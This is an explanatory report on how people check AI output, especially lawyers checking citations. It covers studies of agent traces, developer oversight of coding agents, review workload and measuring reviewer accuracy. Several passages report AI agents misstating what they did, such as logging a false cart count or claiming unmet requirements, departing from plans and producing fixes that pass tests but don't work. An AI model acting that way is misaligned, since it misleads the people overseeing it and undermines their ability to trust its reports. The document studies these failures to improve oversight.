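Readers still have to open a linked source to check it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded how people used references in several chatbots. Even on ChatGPT, where people used references most, they hovered over them about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. People were still mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

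Sources can still help people reject wrong answers and accept right ones, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a review of earlier work, reports that people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though some overreliance remained. Yet the physicians in the study of false reliance accepted most of the wrong advice that seemed to have a supporting source. These results may differ because a source helps readers who compare it carefully with the claim but misleads those who take a citation or a partial match as proof.

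The review also cites evidence that people engage more with source text when it opens inside the answer, for example in a drop-down panel. A legal tool could therefore show the passage beside the claim and link to the full opinion. Academic peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested that if each check took less effort, they could look at citations they currently skip. They were reluctant to let AI make the judgment for them because they didn't know how reliable it would be.

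### Stated uncertainty

A tool can also indicate its confidence, in words ("I'm not certain, but...") or as a percentage. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which first-person hedges reduced trust in an AI system and made its users more accurate. But hedging can help reviewers find errors only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

Confidence scores have the same weakness when a firm uses them to choose what to check. In Ahuja's test on fund filings, the scores had almost no relation to accuracy. If a tool hedges at random, the errors it states without hedging will look more reliable than they are.

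An accurate confidence score can help a lawyer decide whether to rely on a tool as a general policy. Fok and Weld describe strategy-graded reliance, which means accepting an answer because the tool is expected to do better than the person, and this can be sensible even when a particular answer turns out to be wrong. But before she signs, a lawyer has to know whether a particular case supports a particular sentence, and she can't learn that from a score of 95%. A specific statement such as "I could not open the 2021 decision that cites this case" would be more useful, because she would then know what to read next.

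### Three studies of an agent's steps

An agent's answer may depend on dozens of searches and decisions, so there is far more to show reviewers. Most agents provide a trace, a record of their plan, actions and stated reasons, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of whether people can find errors in a trace. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, an interface that lets people watch and steer an agent as it browses the web and runs code.

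In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. These are the results after they had had a chance to step in:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the log. Participants also found the trace long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

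The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited summary explained the answer in a few sentences, with underlined words that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying a museum membership wanted no guest passes. Participants used each display to judge two wrong answers and one right one.

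| Display | Success on wrong answers | Success on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Our lawyer could make the same mistake with a trace that reads "searched the state's courts, read the leading cases, checked later history". That method is sound, but the agent may still have misread one of the cases.

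For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four finished answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The paper reports averages, from which these counts follow:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
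| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of errors with both displays. They seemed to catch them faster with the new one (Hedges' g = −0.65), but the plausible range includes no difference. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (g = 0.85), and the plausible range just excludes no difference. Both estimates are rough because there were so few participants.

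The researchers suspect that the checklist contributed to the false confidence. They had filled it in from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A tick would be better evidence if it came from a separate source, such as a database lookup. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could confirm particular facts but couldn't tell whether the agent's search was complete.

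Participants valued the list of assumptions, and some in the second study used it to find errors. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. For our lawyer, a note that the agent searched only published opinions would be more useful than another paragraph on why it chose its search terms.

### What one legal product shows

CoCounsel Legal, from Thomson Reuters, for example, has many such features. Colbert (2026), who heads the company's litigation product, describes them in *If You Can’t Verify It, You Can’t Sign It*. The middle column below contains the vendor's claims, and the article gives no test results for them.

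| Feature | What the vendor claims | What a reviewer should bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | Shows its research step by step, and lets the lawyer refine it | A reasonable process can hide a bad step |
| KeyCite, the company's citator | Flags cases that courts have partly overruled and warns of proposed changes to statutes | The lawyer still has to read the later decision |
| Citation ledger | Tracks every source and confirms that the AI read it | This is no evidence that the AI understood the source or that a lawyer read it |
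| Verify | Puts every assertion beside the relevant source passages, with pointers for more research | The passages may leave out an exception |
| Litigation Document Analyzer | Identifies possible misrepresentations of law in a brief | An unflagged statement can still be wrong |

Verify, launched in February 2026, most closely resembles the passages that worked fairly well in the supporting-information experiment. Colbert advises firms to ask vendors whether a lawyer can trace each output to its source. They should also ask how many planted errors lawyers catch with these features on and with them off.

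### What reviewers need from the job

A good display won't help a reviewer who is bored or unsure what her job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) explored this in four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they had needed and designed a better interface on paper.

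Most participants began by regrading everything, which they found slow and frustrating. Some felt useless or bored. One looked for answers that the AI had given full marks, but felt bad about taking points away from students. A reviewer's sympathies may therefore affect which errors she corrects. Our lawyer, for example, may be slow to strike out a case that helps her client.

The researchers identified four needs:

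- a clear role, so that people know whether to redo the work or look for particular errors
- an understanding of where the AI is strong and weak, and how it reached its decisions
- a meaningful contribution, such as rescuing a student whom the AI had wrongly failed
- contact with other reviewers, and a way to discuss decisions with the AI

Participants' paper designs reflected these needs. They grouped unusual or borderline answers, added confidence scores and progress bars, and included a place to share odd answers with colleagues. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers so that reviewers wouldn't regrade them all. Leaving out the buttons may suit someone who oversees a large set of marks, but it wouldn't suit a lawyer, who has to check every authority in a court filing. Some participants wanted a human-like AI colleague, which the researchers warn may increase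 bias.

The workshops are better evidence about motivation than accuracy because they didn't measure how many errors people caught. None of the participants were lawyers, but a law firm could still apply the point about roles with little effort, for instance by telling a second reader to look for overstated holdings rather than to "review the brief".

### One citation check, before and after

Suppose the draft brief says, "The time limit does not run while a partner hides the facts," and cites Case A, a 2018 decision of the state's highest court. The same court narrowed the rule three years later in Case B. The cases and the wording below are invented.

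| Part of the check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence in a long paragraph, with a citation at the end | The sentence on its own, next to its citation |
| Quoted passage | None, only an AI note that Case A "strongly supports" the argument | Text copied from the opinion, with the paragraphs around it: "The period does not run while a partner conceals the facts, provided the plaintiff could not reasonably have discovered them." |
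| Link to the opinion | Opens the first of 30 pages | Opens the opinion at the quoted passage |
| Later history | A green tick marked "verified" | "Case B (2021) limits this rule to active deception", with a link to that passage and the date of the citator search |
| Decision | An "accept all" button for the whole brief | A choice for this citation: supported, supported if reworded, not supported, or cannot tell. Nothing is preselected |

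The old layout gives our lawyer no reason to stop. With the new one, she can see that the draft leaves out the condition about what the plaintiff could have discovered, and that Case B may defeat the argument if the partner merely kept quiet. She can then reword the sentence, look for evidence that the partner lied, or find another argument.

The quoted passage has the most experimental support of the five parts, though none of the experiments tested practising lawyers checking briefs. The case for including the later history and requiring a decision rests on reasoning rather than experiments. She must still read the opinion and search separately for missing authority, but she can start with the quoted passage. The software can hold back the brief until she has made a decision on all 20 citations. If she chooses "cannot tell", the citation should go to a named colleague or come out of the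 brief.

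## What end users and technical staff need from a check

When our lawyer marks a citation "not supported", she has dealt with the error in her own brief. The engineer who maintains the research tool still has to find out whether other lawyers are getting the same error and what causes it. They have different decisions to make about the same mistake, so they need different information.

### Two decisions

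The end user decides whether she can use a particular output for the matter she is working on. Technical staff decide whether to change, restrict or withdraw the tool, so they need to know how often, where and why it fails.

| | End user | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | One sentence, citation or brief | Hundreds or thousands of outputs |
| Useful information | Source passages in context, later case history, what the search covered | Error rates by task and state, logs of searches and retrieved passages, version changes |
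| What they can do | Accept, reword, reject or search further | Fix the search, block a task or restore an earlier version |
| Time available | Minutes or hours before a deadline | Days or weeks |

Each kind of information can mislead the other group. Suppose a vendor tells our lawyer that its tool answered 95% of 1,000 test questions correctly. The tool got 97% right on the 900 questions about large states, but 77% right on the 100 about her own state. An engineer with that breakdown would check whether the tool was missing decisions from her state. Our lawyer, who sees only the 95%, would probably check too little. Even if she knew the 77% figure, she wouldn't know which answers were wrong.

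People with different training read the same figure differently. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) cites fieldwork in which business analysts took an AI system's accuracy score as a measure of whether the system was good or bad overall, while data scientists took it as a sign of the types of error the system made.

Technical staff can misjudge a system's accuracy if they rely only on the errors end users report. Suppose lawyers report 30 errors in 1,000 answers in March and, after an update, 60 errors in 3,000 answers in April. The number of reports has doubled, but the reported error rate has fallen from 3% to 2%. However, lawyers report only the errors they notice. If they noticed 75% of errors in March but only 40% in April, because the new version writes more persuasively, the true rate rose from 4% to 5%. Technical staff therefore need the total number of answers,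 the version that produced each one, and a thoroughly checked sample.

Williams lists the details that should accompany any measured error rate, including the task, document length and type, jurisdiction and tool version. He also points out that an unchanged tool can start giving wrong answers when the law changes.

A detailed log lets an engineer see which search returned nothing, but end users may find it less useful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated a model's reasoning trace as helpful in only 56.5% of responses, the lowest share for any type of explanation. They gave the highest ratings to explanations a model wrote afterwards, independently of how it reached the answer. But the more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers. A firm therefore can't choose what to show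 its lawyers by asking which display they find most helpful.

### Technical knowledge does not prevent overreliance

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested the reasonable expectation that people who build AI systems are harder to mislead. Their study, *Interpreting Interpretability*, looked at data scientists using interpretability tools, which chart how much each input contributes to a model's predictions.

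They gave 11 data scientists a dataset, a trained model, one of two such tools and a short tutorial. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using American census data from 1994. The researchers had built several common problems into the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. They then asked the participants about the relationship between age and income.

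| Problem in the data | Data scientists who found it |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with the average | 4 of 11 |
| One job category under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns with the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 of 11 |

Together they found 11 of a possible 44 problems (25%), even though the questions directed them to the right columns. But 10 of the 11 participants saw the problem when asked a general question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today. The study had no group without the tools, so it doesn't show whether the charts made people worse at finding errors.

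Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious. This happened even when the researchers showed them manipulated charts that made no sense, though less often among more experienced participants. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Kaur and her co-authors (2024) later cited several studies in which both practitioners and lay users misused and over-trusted such tools.

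Ehsan and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. All three took the same steps. One explained why it took each step, one only described the step, and one showed numbers estimating how useful each possible action would be. That robot always chose the action with the highest number.

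Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, and those with an AI background did so more. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same experiment, explains why. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they couldn't fully make sense of them. People without that background assumed that a robot using numbers they couldn't understand must be intelligent.

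The experiment measured impressions, such as how intelligent the robot seemed, so it is evidence about trust rather than reliance. It first appeared as *The Who in Explainable AI* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it is older than its publication date suggests. Both this experiment and the 2020 study used systems quite unlike today's language models, but they show that technical training doesn't reliably protect people from trusting an impressive display.

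Technical training still matters, because an engineer can often investigate a suspicious result in ways a lawyer can't. But Ehsan and colleagues note that developers tend to design explanations for people like themselves. A confidence score or a list of retrieved passages may seem self-explanatory to the engineer who designed the screen, so the firm needs to test it with lawyers.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

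*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is the best account of how technical people check agents. It is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used agents for professional programming. Thirteen had at least seven years' programming experience. These developers are technical, but they are also end users of the coding agents. One said that another team had set up his agent and probably chosen the model, so he just experienced the results.

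The researchers identified four forms of oversight:

- **Control in advance.** Developers write standing instructions, limit what the agent may touch, and list files it must never delete. Some spend a lot of time on this, and others keep the default settings.
- **Joint planning.** They draft a plan with the agent, break the work into small pieces and sometimes write the hardest lines themselves.
- **Live monitoring.** They watch the agent's actions and stop it if it goes off course.
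- **Later review.** They read the changed code, run tests and ask for corrections.

Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward and rarely monitored it live. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who did usually skimmed it. The researchers suspect this is because the developers assigned small tasks, which on production software often took the agent a minute or less. A legal research run may take much longer, so a lawyer can't assume it is as safe to ignore. She may also have trouble correcting it midway. Two developers found redirecting an agent during a run unreliable, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

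The developers' later review varied with the stakes. One read and approved every line of serious production code because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let an agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. Careful review was hard because they found code they hadn't written slower to understand, and each correction could change other parts of the program, so they felt they had to review everything again.

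They used four shortcuts to save time. The last column below gives a legal analogy for each, which is not a finding of the study.

| Shortcut | How it can fail | Legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the plan as an accurate account of what the agent did | The agent departs from the plan | Approving the research method and assuming the agent followed it |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | The tests leave out an important case | Treating a clean citation report as proof that the argument is sound |
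| Skim the output and summaries for anything odd | The error looks ordinary | Scanning the case names and one-line holdings |
| Trust the agent in an unfamiliar area | The reviewer can't recognise an error | Accepting a summary of another state's law |

The fourth shortcut is the most worrying, because people use it when they know least. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another felt safer when two agents agreed, although both can make the same mistake.

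Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything an agent does. That is fair, but the interviews don't show how many errors developers miss with each shortcut. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, and most had generous budgets and early access to new tools, so developers elsewhere may work differently.

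### Why tests can replace reading code, and what lawyers have instead

A software test runs code on an example and compares the result with the known right answer. Suppose a program calculates the last day someone can sue. A test might enter a claim from 3 March 2023 with a two-year limit and check that the program returns 3 March 2025. If an agent rewrites the program, the developer can rerun the test in a fraction of a second. This is very useful when every correction might break something else.

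The test can also catch errors that the developer would miss when reading the code, because it checks what the code does. One interviewed developer argued that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests and guaranteed that the tests captured everything the designer wanted.

That guarantee is very hard to give. If nobody writes a test for a defendant who hid the facts, the deadline program could pass every test and still give our lawyer the wrong date. An agent that writes both the code and the tests may overlook the same case in both. Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite research on agents' software fixes that pass the tests but don't work properly.

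Nobody can run a brief to see whether its argument works. The closest thing is the judge's decision, which comes after filing and usually can't be repeated. Legal work does have some partial equivalents:

- Software can look up every citation and compare every quotation with its source, and can do so again after each edit. This is more like confirming that a program starts than testing what it does, because a real, accurately quoted case may not support the argument.
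- The list of cases our lawyer wrote down before the search works like a small set of tests, although finding every case on it doesn't prove that the search was complete.
- In document review for disclosure, lawyers can test the software with a random sample.

According to Williams, measurement works in document review because the documents form a fixed set, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. A brief usually meets none of these conditions. So although a law firm can automate its citation lookups much as a software company automates its tests, a lawyer still has to read the opinions.

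### What happens when output doubles

AI can increase the amount of work that needs review much faster than a firm can add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code.

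The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% were labeled as written by AI. Not all of the increase was due to AI, and the researchers cautiously estimate that using it raised a developer's output by 46%. Because more people were also contributing, the company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

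The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Multiplying these shares by the growing number of pull requests gives the rough counts below, scaled so that the starting volume is 100.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
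| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. These figures suggest that reviewers can give only so much detailed feedback, and that extra work mostly gets a lighter check. They don't prove that reviewers became careless, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

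As human review declined, automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The available measures of quality stayed roughly stable. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This suggests that human review can decline without software quickly getting worse. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss some defects, failures in use, and code that will be hard to maintain later.

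Public software projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active people may account for much of it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from people with little responsibility for the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI.

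A law firm has less room to lighten its checks because it can't quietly undo a filing. In the running example, looking up the citations and reading the opinions for one brief takes 3 hours and 50 minutes, so a lawyer with 20 hours a week can check five briefs. If AI lets her team draft ten a week, she needs more than 38 hours. Unless the firm frees up more lawyer time or files fewer briefs, she will have to read less of each one.

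### Four kinds of end user

**The signing lawyer** needs the opinions the brief cites, their later history and a record of what others have checked. She also needs enough time and authority to refuse to sign. If a partner has promised the client that the brief will go out tonight, an associate may technically be able to stop it but feel that she can't.

**A junior lawyer or paralegal** often sees the errors first. A paralegal can confirm that cases exist and quotations match, but a lawyer must still read the authorities. Juniors may not know the subject well enough to notice when a holding is surprising, so they need specific instructions, a way to answer "cannot tell", someone senior who will respond, and permission to hold the brief until that person answers.

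**A judge** has to decide which side is right and usually can't see how either side used AI. The opposing brief helps, but both sides may miss the same case. Williams cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-assisted filings ignore controlling decisions from the state's appeals courts. A judge therefore needs links to the cited cases and a separate search for cases both sides missed.

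In a survey that Williams cites, more than 60% of 112 federal judges reported using AI in their work, and 30% used it for legal research. New York's guidance lets judges delegate drafting but not judgment, and recommends that they independently validate AI output. At least one judge has run improvised reliability tests while deciding a case. Asking a tool a few questions may reveal that it is unreliable, but isn't enough to establish that it is reliable.

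**A litigant without a lawyer** may have the same duty as a lawyer but the least means to meet it. In New York, the basic duties of signing a court paper apply to every party. Where a judge has adopted the model rule on AI, litigants without lawyers must also review their papers for invented material, yet many have no one to ask for help. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get no help or too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems.

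AI does help some of these people. It can turn an incoherent complaint into one a judge can follow, although some judges say it has improved the organisation of such filings but not the arguments. Its use seems to be growing. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, software flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. These figures are estimates because such software makes mistakes.

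The tools may also be less reliable for these users. Williams cites research showing that language models tend to accept a false premise in a question rather than correct it. A tenant who asks which case lets her stop paying rent may get a case name even though no such case exists. The same research found that the risks are concentrated among people in lower courts, people with more complex questions, and people least able to judge how far to trust an answer. Han and colleagues cite evidence that laypeople prefer legal advice from language models even when they can tell it apart from a lawyer's.

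Williams found no research on whether litigants without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-written legal documents. These litigants can often check whether a case exists if they have access to a free database and know how to use it. It is much harder for them to decide what the case means or whether a later one changed it. A certificate alone doesn't help with either task, so a court that wants this check to work could offer a citation lookup when people file and direct them to a legal aid worker who can interpret the result.

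### What approval by an IT department means

Firms often publish a list of approved AI tools, and a lawyer may take the list as advice on which tools to rely on. An IT department usually checks security, such as where the vendor stores documents, who can open them, and whether the vendor uses them to train its models. It can do this without testing the tool's legal answers, so a tool that passes could still invent cases. An accurate tool could also fail because it exposes client secrets.

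The New York court system makes this distinction in its AI policy. Its technology division approves the tools that judges and staff may use. According to Williams, approval covers only a product's technical safety, not whether it does a given job well. The policy also describes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research. A chatbot could therefore be approved for court staff but unsuitable for finding cases.

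A firm should decide separately whether a tool is fit for each task. Lawyers who do the task should decide what counts as an error and how many errors they can accept, and technical staff should measure how often the tool makes them. The tool's entry on the firm's list of approved tools could then read: "Cleared for confidential documents. Tested on lease summaries, March version. Not tested for finding controlling cases." The approval for lease summaries should lapse when the vendor changes the model, so someone has to watch for updates.

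The American Bar Association's opinion lets lawyers draw on other people's expertise to understand a tool. Williams objects that specialists have no settled body of evidence to work from. He is mostly right about published evidence, but a specialist could still collect error rates on the firm's own work. Small organisations will find this harder. If a legal aid office checks 50 answers and finds four wrong, the measured error rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 19%.

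### Who should perform each check

The table below assigns the checks in our lawyer's research task. In a small firm, one person may fill several roles.

| Check | Who | Information needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the tool | IT department | Where data goes and who can see it | Block the tool |
| Fitness for legal research | Lawyers in that field, with technical staff | Error rates for this task, state and version | Forbid the task, even if IT has approved the tool |
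| Limits on the agent | Technical staff, on a lawyer's instructions | Which databases and systems the agent can reach | Remove access to email and court filing |
| Research plan | Our lawyer | Question, state, courts, dates and databases | Edit the plan or stop the run |
| Departure from the plan | Our lawyer | What the agent wants to do instead, and why | Refuse, or restart with new instructions |
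| Missing cases | Our lawyer | Her list of expected cases, citator results, a separate search | Reopen the research and delay drafting |
| Existence of cases and accuracy of quotations | Paralegal | The locked text and the official opinions | Hold the brief until someone resolves each problem |
| Support for each statement | Our lawyer | Full opinions and their later history | Reword or remove the statement |
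| Signature | Our lawyer | Who checked what, and in which version | Refuse to sign |
| Filing | Our lawyer, or a colleague who submits it for her | The signed version and the completed record of checks | Refuse to submit an unchecked version |
| Errors found after filing | Our lawyer, with a named partner as backup | Notices from the court or the other side | Correct or withdraw the filing promptly |
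| Repeated errors and new versions | Technical staff | Logs, error reports, total number of answers, version changes | Suspend the tool or restore an earlier version |

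## Testing a check with users and watching it in use

A firm has to watch people review output it already knows to be right or wrong to learn whether they find the errors, even if it has given every check to the right person. It can do some of this testing with a few volunteers before launch, but some problems appear only after lawyers have used the tool for months.

### Six methods

Interviews and observation help a designer decide where a check might go. The methods below test a check once it exists, even if only as a sketch. The sizes given are rough working figures.

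| Method | What it shows | What it hides | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud session | Why a reviewer accepts an error | How often she would miss it when working normally | 5 to 8 people from each group of users |
| Diary study | Skipped checks and workarounds over time | Errors she never noticed | 10 to 15 people for two to four weeks |
| Hidden operator | How people would use a tool that nobody has built yet | The real tool's speed and typical errors | 8 to 12 people per design |
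| Answers before and after advice | Whether advice changed the person's mind | Reliance when she already agreed with the tool | About 30 people per version, with 10 wrong outputs each |
| Seeded errors | Catch rate, and false alarm rate if the set includes right outputs | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant | 40 errors for a rough figure, about 100 for a margin of 10 points |
| Usage logs | What people open, change and skip | Whether their decisions were right | All use over several weeks |

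In a think-aloud session, a reviewer says what she is thinking as she works. Our lawyer might say, "There's a green tick, so I'll move on," which tells the designer what to fix. A few people are enough to expose common problems. If a screen misleads one person in three, the chance that at least one of five participants has the problem is

1 − (2/3)^5 ≈ 87%

For a problem that affects one person in 20, the chance is only 23%. Talking may also slow people down or make them more careful, so a firm shouldn't calculate catch rates from these sessions.

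In a diary study, reviewers write a short note after each check, for example on whether they opened the opinion and what interrupted them. The notes can show that everyone skips a step on filing days. But reviewers forget entries and may not want to admit that they skipped something.

In a hidden-operator (Wizard of Oz) study, a colleague in another room types the answers that the participant believes come from software. Before paying for software that pauses between searching and drafting, a firm could use such a study to find out whether lawyers would accept the pause. The researchers also control which answers are wrong, but errors that a person invents may not resemble a language model's. The researchers should explain the deception to participants afterwards.

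Many experiments use prepared answers for the same reason. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, seven of which used a simulated AI system.

### Answers before and after advice

Researchers can test whether a tool influenced a decision by asking the user for an answer, showing them the AI's answer and then asking again. Raees and Papangelis found this step-by-step design in 20 of the 22 studies.

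*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer already matches the AI's, their second answer reveals nothing about reliance. This can make most of the data useless for measuring reliance. Suppose our lawyer and her tool are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 68 questions out of 100. On the other 32, the tool will be right 16 times and wrong 16 times.

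Those 32 questions determine whether the tool helps her. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the final accuracy, which in this example becomes

0.64 + 0.16 × (share of wrong advice she resists) + 0.16 × (share of right advice she adopts)

The 0.64 is the share of questions that both got right at the start. If she resists 75% of the wrong advice and adopts 75% of the right advice, her final accuracy is 88%. If she always follows the tool, or never does, it is 80%. She gains only by telling good advice from bad when the two are equally accurate, but if the tool is more accurate than she is, a general tendency to accept its advice also helps.

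Asking people for their own answer before showing them the tool's may itself make them think harder. If lawyers will normally see the tool's answer straight away, the experiment needs a group that does too.

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the firm wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 55% to 70%, it needs about 160 decisions on wrong outputs in each group. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so 300 per group is safer, which means 30 people reviewing ten wrong outputs each.

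### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

Suppose a firm gives two reviewers the same 200 outputs and has seeded 40 of them with errors.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 150 of 160 | 134 of 160 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 22 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All outputs accepted | 168 of 200 (84%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Catch rate | 55% | 15% |
| False alarm rate | 6% | 16% |
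| Correct decisions | 86% | 70% |

A and B would have the same acceptance rate in the usage log. But A rejects wrong outputs far more often than right ones, while B rejects right and wrong outputs about equally often. B would have made more correct decisions (80%) by accepting everything.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well a person tells right from wrong, called d′ ("d-prime"):

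d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. For the two reviewers,

A: 0.13 − (−1.53) ≈ 1.7

B: −1.04 − (−0.98) ≈ 0

A d′ of zero means that the reviewer's rejections have nothing to do with whether the output is wrong.

A second measure, the criterion, describes how much evidence a reviewer needs before rejecting an output. It is minus half the sum of the same two z values, which gives 0.7 for A and 1.0 for B. Both values are positive, so both reviewers lean towards accepting.

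A firm should look at both measures, because a new display can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how many. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some saw a recommendation from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ clearly between the groups, but people with a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme. People who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′, but this knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

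Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. It isn't necessarily harmful, because people without AI were very reluctant to accept any theme, even real ones. But the shift would matter in a law office, where missing an invented case does much more harm than checking a real one twice.

With only 40 seeded errors, the catch rates are rough estimates. The 95% interval for A's rate runs from about 40% to 69%, and for B's from 7% to 29%. The intervals don't overlap, so the firm can be confident that A is better at catching errors, but it can't tell whether A would catch more than half of them in the long run. To estimate A's rate to within five points, the firm would need about 380 seeded errors.

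### How a single measure can mislead

A trust questionnaire can suggest that a check works even when reviewers miss most of the drafts that contain errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained deliberate errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 75% of the physicians found the drafts safe, yet they submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average.

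A few careless respondents can also shift the results of a short questionnaire. When Pyae left out five of his 153 respondents because they had given the same answer to all ten questions, the correlation between trust and checking moved from 0.01 to −0.12, though neither figure differs reliably from zero.

To tell from an acceptance rate whether users are rejecting AI drafts, a manager needs to know what the rate is a share of. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of AI drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so only about 200 of every 1,000 drafts would have had a reply. If 19.4% is a share of all drafts, 194 of those 200 replies used one, but if it is a share of the replies, only about 39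 did.

A high acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a hiring manager who considers the candidates an automated system scores highly but rejects the low scorers with a click. A log would record a human decision for every candidate, although the manager reviewed only some of them.

**Override rates.** X-ray machines at many airports project images of weapons onto pictures of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found that individual screeners raised alarms on between 0% and 19% of bags with no projected image. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean a screener is overcautious, because it also includes correct alarms for real weapons.

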